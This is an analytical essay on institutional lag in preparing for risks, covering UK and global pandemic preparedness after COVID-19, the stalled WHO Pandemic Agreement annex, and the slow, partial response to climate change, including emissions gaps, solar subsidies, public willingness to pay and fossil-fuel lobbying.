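In October 2016, Britain rehearsed its response to an influenza pandemic in a three-day exercise called Exercise Cygnus. About 950 people from ministries, hospitals, councils and the emergency services took part. The exercise began in the seventh week of an imaginary pandemic, whose virus could infect up to half the population and cause between 200,000 and 400,000 deaths. The officials who ran the exercise concluded that the country's plans, policies and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic, and they listed 22 lessons. By June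 2020, several months into the COVID-19 pandemic, the government had finished acting on 8 of them. It did not publish the officials' findings until that October.

The delay was partly administrative. In 2018 and 2019 the government moved officials from pandemic planning to planning for a no-deal Brexit, which, unlike a pandemic, had a date.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its first report, on resilience and preparedness, in July 2024. Hallett concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The country had one pandemic strategy, written in 2011 for influenza and never updated. Its planners assumed that nobody could halt a new influenza virus and that trying would waste resources, so they prepared to treat the sick and to cope with as many as 315,000 deaths in 15 weeks. They had no plan for mass testing and tracing, and hardly any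 for quarantine. Ministers abandoned the strategy almost as soon as they needed it. This is a good example of what Hale calls institutional lag.

Influenza was reasonable to fear, since it had caused all three great airborne pandemics of the twentieth century, in 1918, 1957 and 1968. The inquiry also had the advantage of hindsight, but officials knew of the other possibility at the time. In February 2016, eight months before Cygnus, a smaller exercise called Alice had rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, and participants asked for more work on quarantine. The national strategy did not change. Hallett blamed a complicated system of overlapping committees, as well as groupthink among advisers whom ministers rarely challenged.

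The inquiry's second main report, in November 2025, covered decisions made during the pandemic. Hallett called February 2020 "a lost month" because the government knew enough by then to act urgently but did not. It ordered a lockdown only in late March. Better plans might have helped, but the government would still have had to use them.

On the four-level scale of response, a strategy and an exercise are both procedures. Cygnus could have led to a budget for protective equipment and hospital capacity, but mostly it didn't. Hallett recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. Britain's next one after Cygnus was Exercise Pegasus, held nine years later in the autumn of 2025.

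### An index with the United States in first place

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the first Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to an outbreak, and on their health systems, compliance with international norms and wider risks such as political instability. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. New Zealand came 35th and Vietnam 50th. By the end of 2020 the United States had recorded about 350,000 deaths from COVID-19, Vietnam 35 and New Zealand 25.

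The index scored countries' preparedness and did not forecast deaths. Researchers answered 140 questions about each country, mostly from published documents, so a country earned points for having a law, a plan or a laboratory network, whether or not its leaders would use them. The compilers stressed that no country was fully prepared and that the average score was only 40.2. Even the United States ranked 175th for access to health care.

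Still, an index of preparedness should have some connection with what happens in a pandemic, and early studies found none in the expected direction. Haider and colleagues (2020) compared countries' scores with how quickly they detected COVID-19 and how many people died of it, and found no sign that higher scores went with better results. A 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet*, by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, found that neither this index nor the WHO's own measures of preparedness had a meaningful association with infection rates, but that trust did. If the association were causal, raising trust between citizens in every country to at least the Danish level would have prevented about 40 per cent of infections worldwide. That is a large assumption, because countries where people trust each other more may also differ in many other ways.

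Comparing scores directly with deaths can mislead, because countries with high scores tend to be rich, and rich countries have older populations and count their dead more carefully. Suppose COVID-19 kills 10 of every 1,000 people it infects in an old country and 2 of every 1,000 in a young one. The old country prepares well and holds infections to 20 per cent of its population, while the young one does nothing and 40 per cent catch the virus. The old country still has the higher death rate, at 2 per 1,000 residents compared with 0.8 in the young one.

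| | Infected, per 1,000 people | Deaths per 1,000 infected | True deaths per 1,000 people | Share of deaths recorded | Recorded deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, well-prepared country | 200 | 10 | 2.0 | All | 2.0 |
| Young, unprepared country | 400 | 2 | 0.8 | One-third | 0.27 |

On these invented figures preparation halved the infections, and the prepared country still appears to have done seven times worse.

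Ledesma and colleagues (2023), in *BMJ Global Health*, corrected for both problems by estimating excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number normally expected, and adjusting them for age. After these corrections, countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths. Some of the researchers had helped to produce the index, so they had an interest in the result, but the corrections were appropriate. Most likely, capacity helped on average and the United States was an exception because it used its considerable capacity badly, which a ranking could not have shown in advance.

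### Money after each alarm

The United States offers the clearest record of what happens to budgets, because Congress pays for epidemics in special bills.

| Alarm | What Congress provided |
|---|---|
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Preparedness grants to states and cities, $940 million in 2002 |
| Bird flu, 2005 | About $6.1 billion in two bills |
| Swine flu, 2009 | $7.65 billion |
| Ebola, 2014 | $5.4 billion |
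| Zika, 2016 | $1.1 billion |

Each sum followed an outbreak or an attack, and much of it paid for the response to that emergency. Whether preparedness lasts depends on what Congress spends in years without an emergency. Trust for America's Health, a non-profit group that tracks these budgets annually, reports that the grants to states and cities fell from $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2020. Prices rose by about 44 per cent in that time, so the grants lost about half their purchasing power. A companion programme for hospitals fell from $515 million in 2004 to about $276 million in 2020.

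COVID-19, the worst pandemic in a century, hardly changed this. The grants to states and cities are the main federal programme that helps local health departments prepare for the next pandemic. By 2023 they had risen to $735 million, 9 per cent more than in 2020, but prices had risen by about 18 per cent, so the grants fell slightly in real terms.

Emergency money also arrives late and runs out early. President Obama asked Congress for Zika funds in February 2016 and got them at the end of September. In the meantime, his administration moved more than $500 million from the Ebola response. About $1 billion of the Ebola money was meant to strengthen disease surveillance abroad over five years. Early in 2018, as that money ran down, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention made plans to scale back this work in 39 of 49 countries. The government also never properly replaced the tens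 of millions of high-grade masks it handed out from the national stockpile during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Such masks were among the first supplies hospitals ran short of in 2020.

International aid for health also rose and then fell. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre at the University of Washington, estimates that it peaked at about $80 billion in 2021 and fell to about $39 billion in 2025. Much of the peak was COVID-19 relief, such as vaccines and treatment, which nobody expected to last. But aid has since fallen below its pre-pandemic level. According to GPMB's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026), development assistance is now as low as it was in 2009.

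Some of the cuts have made outbreaks harder to notice. Countries submitted 18 national immunisation surveys for 2025, down from 50 the year before, according to UNICEF officials cited in Oman Observer's *UN warns of cracks in global immunisation system* (2026). Low vaccination rates are an early sign of where measles and other diseases will return, but there will now be no good vaccination figures for most of the countries that dropped their surveys.

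Some of the preparedness built after an outbreak lasts. SARS led to a treaty and Ebola led to CEPI, and both still exist. After COVID-19, the World Bank and the WHO created the Pandemic Fund to help poorer countries prepare, and donors promised it about $2 billion in its first two years. The two organisations had estimated that an extra $10.5 billion a year in international funding was needed.

### What early research bought

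Preparation helped most in vaccine design, a field few voters had heard of. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Within two days, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on the design of a vaccine. The first volunteer received it on 16 March, and on 2 December Britain authorised a similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech. The fastest previous vaccine, for mumps, took about four years to develop.

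IPPS's *Implementation Report 2026* (2026) attributes the speed to science, policy and global solidarity working together. IPPS is a secretariat that tracks efforts to have vaccines, tests and treatments ready within 100 days of the next pandemic threat. Much of the credit belongs to work done long before. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter messenger RNA, the molecule that carries instructions for making proteins, so that the body does not attack it. Researchers working on MERS learned how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that the immune system most needs to recognise. Scientists at Oxford had been testing a MERS vaccine in people since 2018 and adapted its design for COVID-19.

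All this cost little compared with the response to the pandemic. Lalani and colleagues (2023), in the *BMJ*, traced $337 million of American public money that went into the research behind messenger RNA vaccines over the decades before the pandemic. Once the pandemic had begun, the government spent nearly a hundred times as much, mostly on buying doses. Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that COVID-19 vaccines of all kinds prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year of use. If only 1 per cent of that is attributed to the early American research, the research cost about $1,700 per life saved. Shulman and Thornley noted that the US Department of Transportation is willing to spend at least $7 million to save a life.

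This sum makes the research look somewhat cheaper than it was, because it includes only spending on the approach that succeeded. It leaves out the approaches that failed and what companies and other countries spent. The research would still be a bargain at a hundred times the cost.

Most of the scientists were not preparing for a pandemic in any organised way, and those who were had trouble finding money. Peter Hotez and Maria Elena Bottazzi, in Texas, had manufactured a SARS vaccine by 2016, but SARS had been gone for more than a decade and they could find nobody to pay for human trials. In August 2025 the US health department began to wind down 22 projects on messenger RNA vaccines worth nearly $500 million, more than the total Lalani and colleagues found for all the years before the pandemic.

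Research on one germ also doesn't always help against its relatives. The Ebola vaccine that came out of the West African epidemic targets the Zaire species of the virus. In May 2026 the WHO declared an emergency over another species, Bundibugyo, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. By early November the epidemic had killed nearly 5,000 people and infected more than 10,000, according to figures from WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus in Newsbeast's *Ο Έμπολα υπογραμμίζει την επείγουσα ανάγκη για μια συνθήκη για τις πανδημίες* (2026).

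### A treaty without its annex

In December 2021 the World Health Assembly, where the WHO's member states make decisions, commissioned a treaty on pandemics. Negotiators were supposed to finish it by May 2024, but by then they had fully approved only 17 of its articles, The Edition reported. The Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but only because countries had agreed to put off the hardest part.

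The postponed part is an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing". If a poor country discovers a new virus and shares samples and genetic data at once, companies elsewhere can start on a vaccine. But the country then has nothing left to bargain with, and wealthier countries may buy up the first doses. Indonesia faced this problem in 2007, when it stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO after learning that a foreign company was making a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Countries settled that dispute in 2011, but only for influenza.

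Under the Pandemic Agreement, participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of their vaccines, tests and treatments as they produce them during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation. The agreement's annex has to settle which manufacturers count as participants and what they must sign. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reported that African countries insist access to samples and data is inseparable from benefits. They have proposed a system in which samples and data stay under the control of the country or region they come from, and a company gets access only after it signs a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO. Nigeria also wants technology transfer and local production to be obligations, according to Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement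 Annex, Propose New ‘Method’*.

The opposing argument is that companies can often get a virus's genetic sequence anyway, so strict conditions might slow research and achieve little. Pakistan, speaking for its region, replied that data that happen to be available somewhere are no substitute for timely and traceable access, and that countries will share faster when they can see what they get in return. Both sides have a point, because the system would deliver no vaccines if companies refused to join and might receive no samples if poor countries distrusted it.

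The annex was due in May 2026. In February, Tedros still expressed confidence that negotiators would meet that deadline (Health Policy Watch, *Tedros expresses confidence that pandemic talks will meet absolute deadline*). In March, he warned against the "dangerous temptation" to take more time, since agreement would only get harder, and said that without the annex the treaty would exist only on paper (CNA, *WHO chief urges countries to complete pandemic agreement*, 2026). On 1 May, the negotiators decided to take more time. The new deadline is May 2027, and countries cannot sign or ratify the Pandemic Agreement until the annex is finished (WHO, 2026).

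A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without an agreed text. Member states spoke of progress and renewed their promise to finish by May, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), and three more sessions will follow between January and March. Tedros told them, "The deadline is not May. The deadline is the next pandemic", according to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article in a Canadian outlet that is hostile to the treaty. He is right, but that deadline puts little pressure on negotiators, and countries face no visible penalty for missing the one in May.

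Delay can also weaken the negotiations. In Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026), Anne-Claire Amprou, the French diplomat who co-chaired the final stage of the original negotiations, warned in September that long talks lose the diplomats and health experts who were there at the start. She returned as co-chair two months later. Budget cuts at the WHO have limited the negotiators' access to translators. The United States, previously the WHO's largest funder, has left the organisation; the American government says the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026.

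### Whether the world is safer

On 18 May 2026, the day after the WHO declared the Ebola emergency, the Board that issued the 2019 warning published its last report. In it, the Board reviewed a decade of international health emergencies and concluded that the world is not safer from pandemics. Scientific American's *The world is more at risk of a pandemic now* quotes the report's finding that reforms had not kept pace with rising risk.

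One of its measures is how long vaccines take to reach poor countries. For COVID-19 it was 17 months, about eleven of which scientists spent developing and testing a new vaccine. For mpox, a relative of smallpox that caused two international emergencies between 2022 and 2025, affected low-income countries waited almost two years from the start of the outbreak, even though a vaccine was already on the market when it began. The whole delay came from approving, paying for and delivering that vaccine.

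Two epidemics are too few to establish a trend, and mpox killed far fewer people, which partly explains why donors moved more slowly. The Board's framework has 90 indicators covering risk, preparedness and impact, but its 2026 report concentrated on impact. A run of severe outbreaks could worsen the impact figures even if countries had become better at handling outbreaks. WHO's *Six years after COVID-19’s global alarm* (2026) is milder than the Board's report. It answers "yes and no" to whether the world is better prepared than in 2020, citing concrete steps that have strengthened preparedness but also the fragility of that progress.

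The two verdicts differ less than they seem to. The world has more institutions, rules and vaccine technologies than in 2019, but less money and cooperation to make use of them. The Board, whose own mandate ends this year, asked governments for a permanent, independent body to monitor pandemic risk.

### How long the response took

The table dates each level of response to COVID-19 from 30 January 2020, when the WHO declared an international emergency.

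| Level | Step | Date | Years since January 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | More than twenty national leaders call for a pandemic treaty | March 2021 | 1.2 |
| Procedure | World Health Assembly commissions the treaty | December 2021 | 1.8 |
| Budget | Pandemic Fund begins | September 2022 | 2.6 |
| Binding rule | Amended International Health Regulations come into force | September 2025 | 5.6 |
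| Binding rule | Annex to the Pandemic Agreement is due | May 2027 | 7.3 |

The lag is 2.6 years if the Pandemic Fund counts as a large commitment of money, but 5.6 years is the fairer figure, given the gap between $2 billion in total and $10.5 billion a year. The amended regulations strengthen the rules on detecting threats and improve access to finance and medical supplies, as The Independent Panel's *It's time to deliver a PABS Annex* (2026) points out. But they do not guarantee anyone a share of the vaccines.

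For that, the Pandemic Agreement must come into force, which requires 60 ratifications as well as the annex, according to APAnews' *WHO warns of imminent pandemic risk*. The WHO's tobacco treaty, which needed only 40 ratifications, took 21 months to come into force after it was adopted. At that pace, and if countries keep to their new deadline, the agreement will take effect early in 2029, nine years after the COVID-19 emergency began. Shulman and Thornley used a risk of 1 per cent a year for a pandemic as damaging as COVID-19, which implies about a 9 per cent chance of another one within nine years. Marani and colleagues (2021), who studied four centuries of epidemics, put the yearly risk of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 nearer to 2 per cent, which would raise the chance to about 17 per cent.

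None of these lags accounts for funding that falls after the decision to prepare, and the formula for usable preparation time assumes that a society keeps paying. Suppose a country needs ten years of full funding to build a working defence against pandemics. It pays in full for three years after an outbreak, while people remember it, and then pays 30 per cent for the next seven. Under the formula, this counts as ten years of preparation, but the country has paid for only 3 + 7 × 0.3 = 5.1 years' worth. The masks it bought in the first year have also expired by then.

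## Climate change: early agreement and a partial response

A country that neglects its pandemic defences may suffer no harm for decades, but each year's carbon dioxide emissions add to global warming, because much of the gas stays in the air for centuries. Scientists agreed on the basic danger in 1979. Governments have since adopted treaties, taxes and subsidies, and some of these have worked, but yearly emissions from fossil fuels have almost doubled.

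### From the Charney report to Paris

In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences asked nine scientists, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, whether anyone should trust the early computer models of a warming climate. They looked for an overlooked effect that might cancel the warming but found none. They estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C, with a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, still gave 3°C as its best estimate but narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4°C. In the foreword to Charney's report, Verner Suomi pointed out that the oceans would slow the visible warming, so "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

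Charney's group agreed that rising carbon dioxide would warm the climate, but left open whether the warming had begun. In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee that he was 99 per cent sure the recent warming was not a natural fluctuation. Many of his colleagues thought this premature. The United Nations set up the IPCC the same year, and in 1995 the panel concluded that the balance of evidence suggested a human influence on the climate. Today between 97 and 99.9 per cent of the peer-reviewed literature attributes climate change to human activity, according to *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*.

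The treaties came more slowly. The table sets each step beside that year's emissions of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement.

| Year | Step | What it obliged countries to do | Emissions (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Charney report | Nothing | 20 |
| 1988 | Hansen's testimony; the IPCC begins | Nothing | 22 |
| 1992 | UN climate convention | Report emissions; rich countries also aim to return to 1990 levels by 2000 | 23 |
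| 1997 | Countries adopt the Kyoto Protocol | Nothing until enough of them ratify it | 24 |
| 2005 | Kyoto comes into force | Most rich countries must limit emissions from 2008 to 2012 | 30 |
| 2015 | Paris Agreement | Every member submits a plan, but need not achieve it | 35 |
| 2025 | Latest full year | | 38 |

The first binding international limits took effect 26 years after the Charney report. The lag is 40 years if counted from 1965, when President Johnson's science advisers warned him about carbon dioxide, and 17 years if counted from Hansen's testimony. Some countries acted sooner on their own. Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990, 11 years after the Charney report.

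Kyoto ended the response lag but did little to slow global emissions. The United States signed it but never ratified it. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that spared developing countries, and Kyoto set no limits for China or India. The countries with limits met them as a group, helped considerably by the collapse of heavy industry in the former communist states after 1990. By contrast, nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, because each could set its own target and would not break the treaty by missing it.

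Global emissions have yet to begin a lasting fall, 47 years after the Charney report. Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects that fossil CO2 emissions will drop by 0.4 per cent this year, to 38.2 billion tonnes. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) suggests that this is partly because the Iran conflict has reduced oil use. Emissions also fell during the financial crisis of 2009 and the pandemic of 2020, and recovered both times. When deforestation and peat fires are included, carbon dioxide emissions are projected to rise in 2026, from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes.

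### The gap in 2026

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, countries agreed to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try for 1.5°C. Every year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares projected emissions with the levels needed to meet these goals. In its *Emissions Gap Report 2026*, published in October, UNEP concluded that the world can no longer avoid passing 1.5°C by a substantial margin. In 2015, scientists expected warming to reach 1.5°C in about 2045. The European climate service Copernicus now expects this in 2029, according to La Opinión's *Cinco años sin avances*, so the expected date has moved 16 years earlier in 11 years.

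Total greenhouse gas emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025. This unit converts methane and other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. The total was 0.1 billion tonnes lower than in 2024, but Down To Earth's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* gives the margin of error as 5.5 billion tonnes, so the difference is too small to show whether emissions fell.

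The Mail & Guardian reported UNEP's projections for 2100:

- If governments keep their current policies, warming could reach 2.8°C.
- If they also carry out all their pledges for 2030 and 2035, it would be 2.6°C.
- If they meet their distant net-zero targets as well, it would be about 2.1°C.

The pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035. On the path with the lowest overshoot of 1.5°C that UNEP still considers possible, emissions fall by 45 per cent in that time. The difference is 18 to 20 billion tonnes a year, about a third of current global emissions. Even on that path, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and has only a 50 per cent chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100.

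The return would also depend on removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air and storing it permanently. Trees already do some of this, but the Global Carbon Project estimates that machines and other new methods now remove less in a year than fossil fuels emit in 30 minutes. UNEP doubts whether removal on the necessary scale is feasible.

A country can also meet its pledge while its emissions rise. UNEP expects six members of the G20 group of large economies to meet their unconditional 2030 targets under current policies. One is India, whose target limits emissions relative to the size of its economy. India's total emissions will probably keep rising, and the Global Carbon Project forecasts a 4.4 per cent increase in its fossil emissions this year.

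### What five more years cost

UNEP's lead author Anne Olhoff said that every five years of emissions at the present level raise peak warming by about 0.1°C (Scripps News, *UN report calls out US emissions*). Warming rises roughly in proportion to the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted, and the IPCC's best estimate is 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. Five years at about 40 billion tonnes a year add 200 billion tonnes, which corresponds to 0.09°C.

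Bill Hare, who runs the research group Climate Analytics, estimates that a tenth of a degree of warming would expose another 140 million people to dangerous heat, the Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026). People have released about 1,250 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide since 1990, nearly half of all they have ever emitted. At the IPCC's estimate of warming per tonne, this accounts for more than 0.5°C. No government could have stopped all of those emissions, so the avoidable part is smaller. Climate Analytics' *What has the Paris Agreement done for us?* attributes about 0.1°C of warming to insufficient action since 2015.

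Delay also leaves less time to cut emissions. Suppose the world can emit another 600 billion tonnes before it passes some limit, and now emits 40 billion a year. If emissions fall in a straight line to zero, they average 20 billion a year, which leaves 600 / 20 = 30 years to replace power stations, cars and furnaces. If emissions first stay level for five years, they use up 200 billion tonnes, and the remaining 400 billion leave only 20 years. Each year of delay therefore takes two years off the time for the work, compared with one year for the invented town in the flood example.

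By the same calculation, there is no longer a realistic chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The Global Carbon Project estimates that the world can emit only another 150 billion tonnes of CO2 before warming reaches that level. If emissions fell in a straight line from this year's 43.3 billion tonnes, they would have to reach zero in about seven years to stay within that limit.

### What the American exit changed

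The United States formally left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026. Olhoff expects the change in American policy to add about 0.1°C to warming by 2100. UNEP's projection for fully implemented pledges rose from 2.3–2.5°C in its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* to 2.6°C. Daily Sabah reported that upward revisions of past emissions explain part of the rise. The projection for current policies stayed at 2.8°C.

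Some of this reflects a change in UNEP's accounting. UNEP used to count the American pledge among the promises that countries might keep, but it now uses current American policies instead. This narrowed the gap between pledges and policies without any government doing more. The old pledge had meant little since the government that made it left office, so removing it mostly corrected an overly optimistic estimate.

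The Trump administration has also ordered coal plants to stay open, relaxed fuel-efficiency rules for vehicles and ended tax credits for wind and solar projects. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, though the increase was about 0.2 per cent of the world total. A single year is weak evidence of the policies' effect. Cold weather and expensive natural gas had pushed up coal use, and the Global Carbon Project expects American fossil emissions to fall by 1.3 per cent in 2026.

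The larger danger is that other countries will follow the United States. Johan Rockström, who directs the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, thinks they already reduce their efforts when the largest historical polluter does little, which would make UNEP's 0.1°C an underestimate. He may be right, though there is little sign of this in the formal record so far. Apart from the United States, Argentina and Saudi Arabia are the only G20 members that have not submitted new plans with targets for 2035.

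### A degree less than expected

In 2015 Climate Action Tracker, an independent project that assesses governments' climate policies, projected 3.6°C of warming by 2100 under the policies then in place. By late 2025 its projection had fallen to 2.6°C (*Warming Projections Global Update*, 2025). At UNEP's rate of 0.1°C per five years, present emissions would take fifty years to cause that one degree of warming.

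Projected warming fell by the whole degree in the first five years after Paris, but action has stalled in the five years since, according to Daily Sabah's *Report warns world headed for ‘irrecoverable’ climate overshoot*. The project's November 2026 figure is 2.7°C, slightly worse than a year earlier, Common Dreams reports in *World Barreling Toward 'Irrecoverable Overshoot of 1.5°C,' Report Warns During COP31*.

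These projections are less reliable than they look because the modellers keep changing their methods. Climate Action Tracker warns that its figures reflect such changes as well as real action, and a new treatment of China explains most of the latest fall, from 2.7 to 2.6°C in 2025. The improvement looks even larger in UNEP's figures, but that comparison is less reliable. UNEP's 2015 report had a baseline of about 4°C, as Climate Central notes. That baseline left out recent climate policies, so comparing it with today's 2.8°C credits governments for action they had already taken by 2015.

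Actual emissions are a better check, and their growth has slowed. Total carbon dioxide emissions grew by 1.7 per cent a year in the decade before last and by 0.3 per cent a year in the past decade. If emissions had kept growing at the faster rate, they would have reached about 49 billion tonnes in 2025 instead of 42.8 billion. Slower economic growth in China and elsewhere may account for some of the difference.

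Policy deserves part of the credit. UNEP reviewed more than 220 evaluations of climate policies and found that policies aimed at the electricity sector had cut emissions by an average of 9 per cent, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Carbon taxes and emissions trading were associated with cuts of 5 to 13 per cent. These effects are useful but modest, and many countries have no such policies.

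The other part is cheap solar and wind power. Since 2015, solar capacity has grown seven times faster than UNEP's scenarios projected that year, and renewable capacity as a whole has grown three times faster. Solar, wind and electric vehicles now meet two-thirds of the growth in the world's demand for energy. Governments paid for much of what made the technology cheap, so it is hard to divide credit for the missing degree between governments and engineers.

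### How early subsidies made solar power cheap

In 2000 Germany passed a law that let anyone with solar panels sell the electricity at a guaranteed price for 20 years. The price was about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, more than ten times the cost of power from a coal plant, and other customers paid the difference through their bills. This was a very expensive way to cut Germany's own emissions, but it gave manufacturers a market they could rely on, and they borrowed to build bigger factories, first in Germany and Japan and then mostly in China.

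The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly a fifth each time the total number ever made has doubled. The world had a little over 1 gigawatt of solar capacity in 2000 and nearly 2,000 gigawatts by the end of 2024, which is more than ten doublings. Ten cuts of a fifth reduce a price to about 11 per cent of its starting level (0.8¹⁰). The cost of electricity from new solar plants fell even faster, by about 90 per cent between 2010 and 2023, according to estimates by the International Renewable Energy Agency.

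The early doublings of solar capacity are by far the cheapest to subsidize. At the same subsidy per panel, doubling the world's total from 1 gigawatt to 2 costs a thousandth as much as doubling it from 1,000 to 2,000, and brings the same percentage cut in price. This is why a few rich countries could lower the price for everybody.

The pattern does not prove that subsidies caused the fall, because lower prices also increase sales. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) tried to separate the causes by working out how much each change in design and manufacture had saved. They attributed about 60 per cent of the fall in panel costs between 1980 and 2012 to larger factories, private research and manufacturing experience, all of which depend on a growing market. Governments created most of that market. Much of the rest of the fall came from research that governments also helped to fund.

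Some of these governments acted for reasons other than climate change. Japan and Denmark began to support solar and wind power after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and China wanted an export industry. Some of what now looks like a response to the warnings was therefore luck, though Germany's law named climate protection among its aims.

### Do people want it?

The best evidence against public indifference as the explanation for the slow response is a survey that Andre and colleagues published in 2024, which Our World in Data summarises. Nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries took part in 2021 and 2022. Of these, 69 per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming, which is within the range of published estimates of what fighting it would cost. Another 6 per cent said they would give less, and 89 per cent wanted their government to do more.

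Respondents also guessed what share of their compatriots would give the 1 per cent. The average guess was 43 per cent, 26 points too low, and the average was too low in all 125 countries. Each extra point in a person's guess went with a 0.46-point higher chance that they would give themselves. If that link is causal, correcting the whole error would raise willingness by 26 × 0.46, or about 12 points. It may not be causal, because people who would give may simply assume that others are like them.

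People can say yes to an interviewer without paying anything, so the researchers checked the answers of about 2,000 Americans against a real donation task. Those who said yes gave 43 per cent more to a climate charity than those who said no. The answers are therefore somewhat informative, but they don't commit anyone to a particular tax. In 2018 the French government dropped a planned rise in fuel tax after weeks of protest by the "yellow vests". Voters in Washington State, one of the greener parts of America, rejected a carbon price in 2016 and again in 2018. The state's legislature passed one anyway in 2021, and in 2024 voters refused by a wide margin to repeal it, so a carbon price may be easier to keep than to introduce.

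People in the richest countries, where contributions would matter most, were also the least willing to pay. In the richest fifth of countries, 62 per cent of people would give the 1 per cent, compared with 78 per cent in the poorest fifth, where people emit far less.

### Whether distance in time makes people care less

Psychologists have long suspected that people discount climate change because it seems far away. This "psychological distance" can be in time, place, social similarity or certainty. Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2012) found in a British survey that people who felt closer to climate change were more concerned about it. But concern might make climate change feel closer, rather than the other way round.

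In an experiment reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One intervention described recent disasters in the participant's own country to make the danger feel closer. It strengthened belief in climate change by 2.3 per cent, more than any other intervention, though belief was already high at about 86 per cent. Another asked people to write a letter to a child who would read it decades later, which raised support for climate policies by 2.6 per cent. None of the 11 persuaded people to do more of a tedious task that got real trees planted, and several made them do less.

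Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) reviewed opinion polls and experiments and concluded that researchers had overestimated the problem of climate change seeming distant. Most people already think it is happening now and affects places like their own, and making it seem closer does not reliably lead them to act.

Distance was probably not what held back the response to climate change. In 1989, when most of the harm lay decades ahead, Gallup found that 63 per cent of Americans worried about the greenhouse effect a great deal or a fair amount. The share was roughly the same in its polls of the 2020s, when the danger was some 35 years closer. Ignorance of the science does not explain the response any better. People underestimate the agreement among scientists, with average guesses between 65 and 71 per cent in six European countries. But learning the true figure in the 27-country experiment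 made people's guesses much more accurate without directly increasing their support for public action.

### Free-riders, costs and opponents

Like the towns along the invented river, countries would rather have their neighbours pay for protection. Economists usually explain weak climate treaties by this free-riding, and the Senate's vote before Kyoto fits that explanation well.

Free-riding probably explains why countries promise so little more than they would have done anyway, but it is less good at explaining why some did so much. Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) argued that governments rarely make their climate policies depend on what others do. Europe, Japan and Canada ratified Kyoto after President Bush had rejected it, and Germany paid for solar panels whose main benefit went to the rest of the world. Aklin and Mildenberger think the decisive fights are within countries, between those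 who would gain from a climate policy and those who would lose.

High costs explain more of the early delay. Fossil fuels supplied about four-fifths of the world's energy in 1990, and a coal plant can run for forty years. The ozone treaty, by contrast, mainly required a fairly small industry to change its products. France had moved most of its electricity to nuclear power in about fifteen years, to escape dependence on imported oil, so cost was not an absolute barrier even then. But few countries wanted to copy France, and developing countries that needed power quickly usually chose coal.

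The companies with the most to lose also organised early. American oil, coal and car firms founded the Global Climate Coalition in 1989, about a year after Hansen's testimony, and it spent the next decade casting doubt on the science and lobbying against Kyoto. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) showed that scientists at Exxon, a coalition member, had been predicting global warming accurately since the late 1970s. In Washington State, oil companies supplied most of the roughly $31 million spent opposing the carbon price in 2018.

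The effect of lobbying is hard to measure, but Meng and Rode (2019) estimated it for the bill that came closest to giving the United States a national limit on carbon emissions. The House of Representatives passed the bill 219 to 212 in 2009, and the Senate never voted on it. Meng and Rode used share price movements to infer which firms expected to gain or lose, and estimated that the combined lobbying for and against the bill lowered its chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points. That is a serious effect, but the recession and the Senate's rules could also explain much of the bill's failure. Lobbying by private companies also explains little about China, where the state itself built the coal plants.

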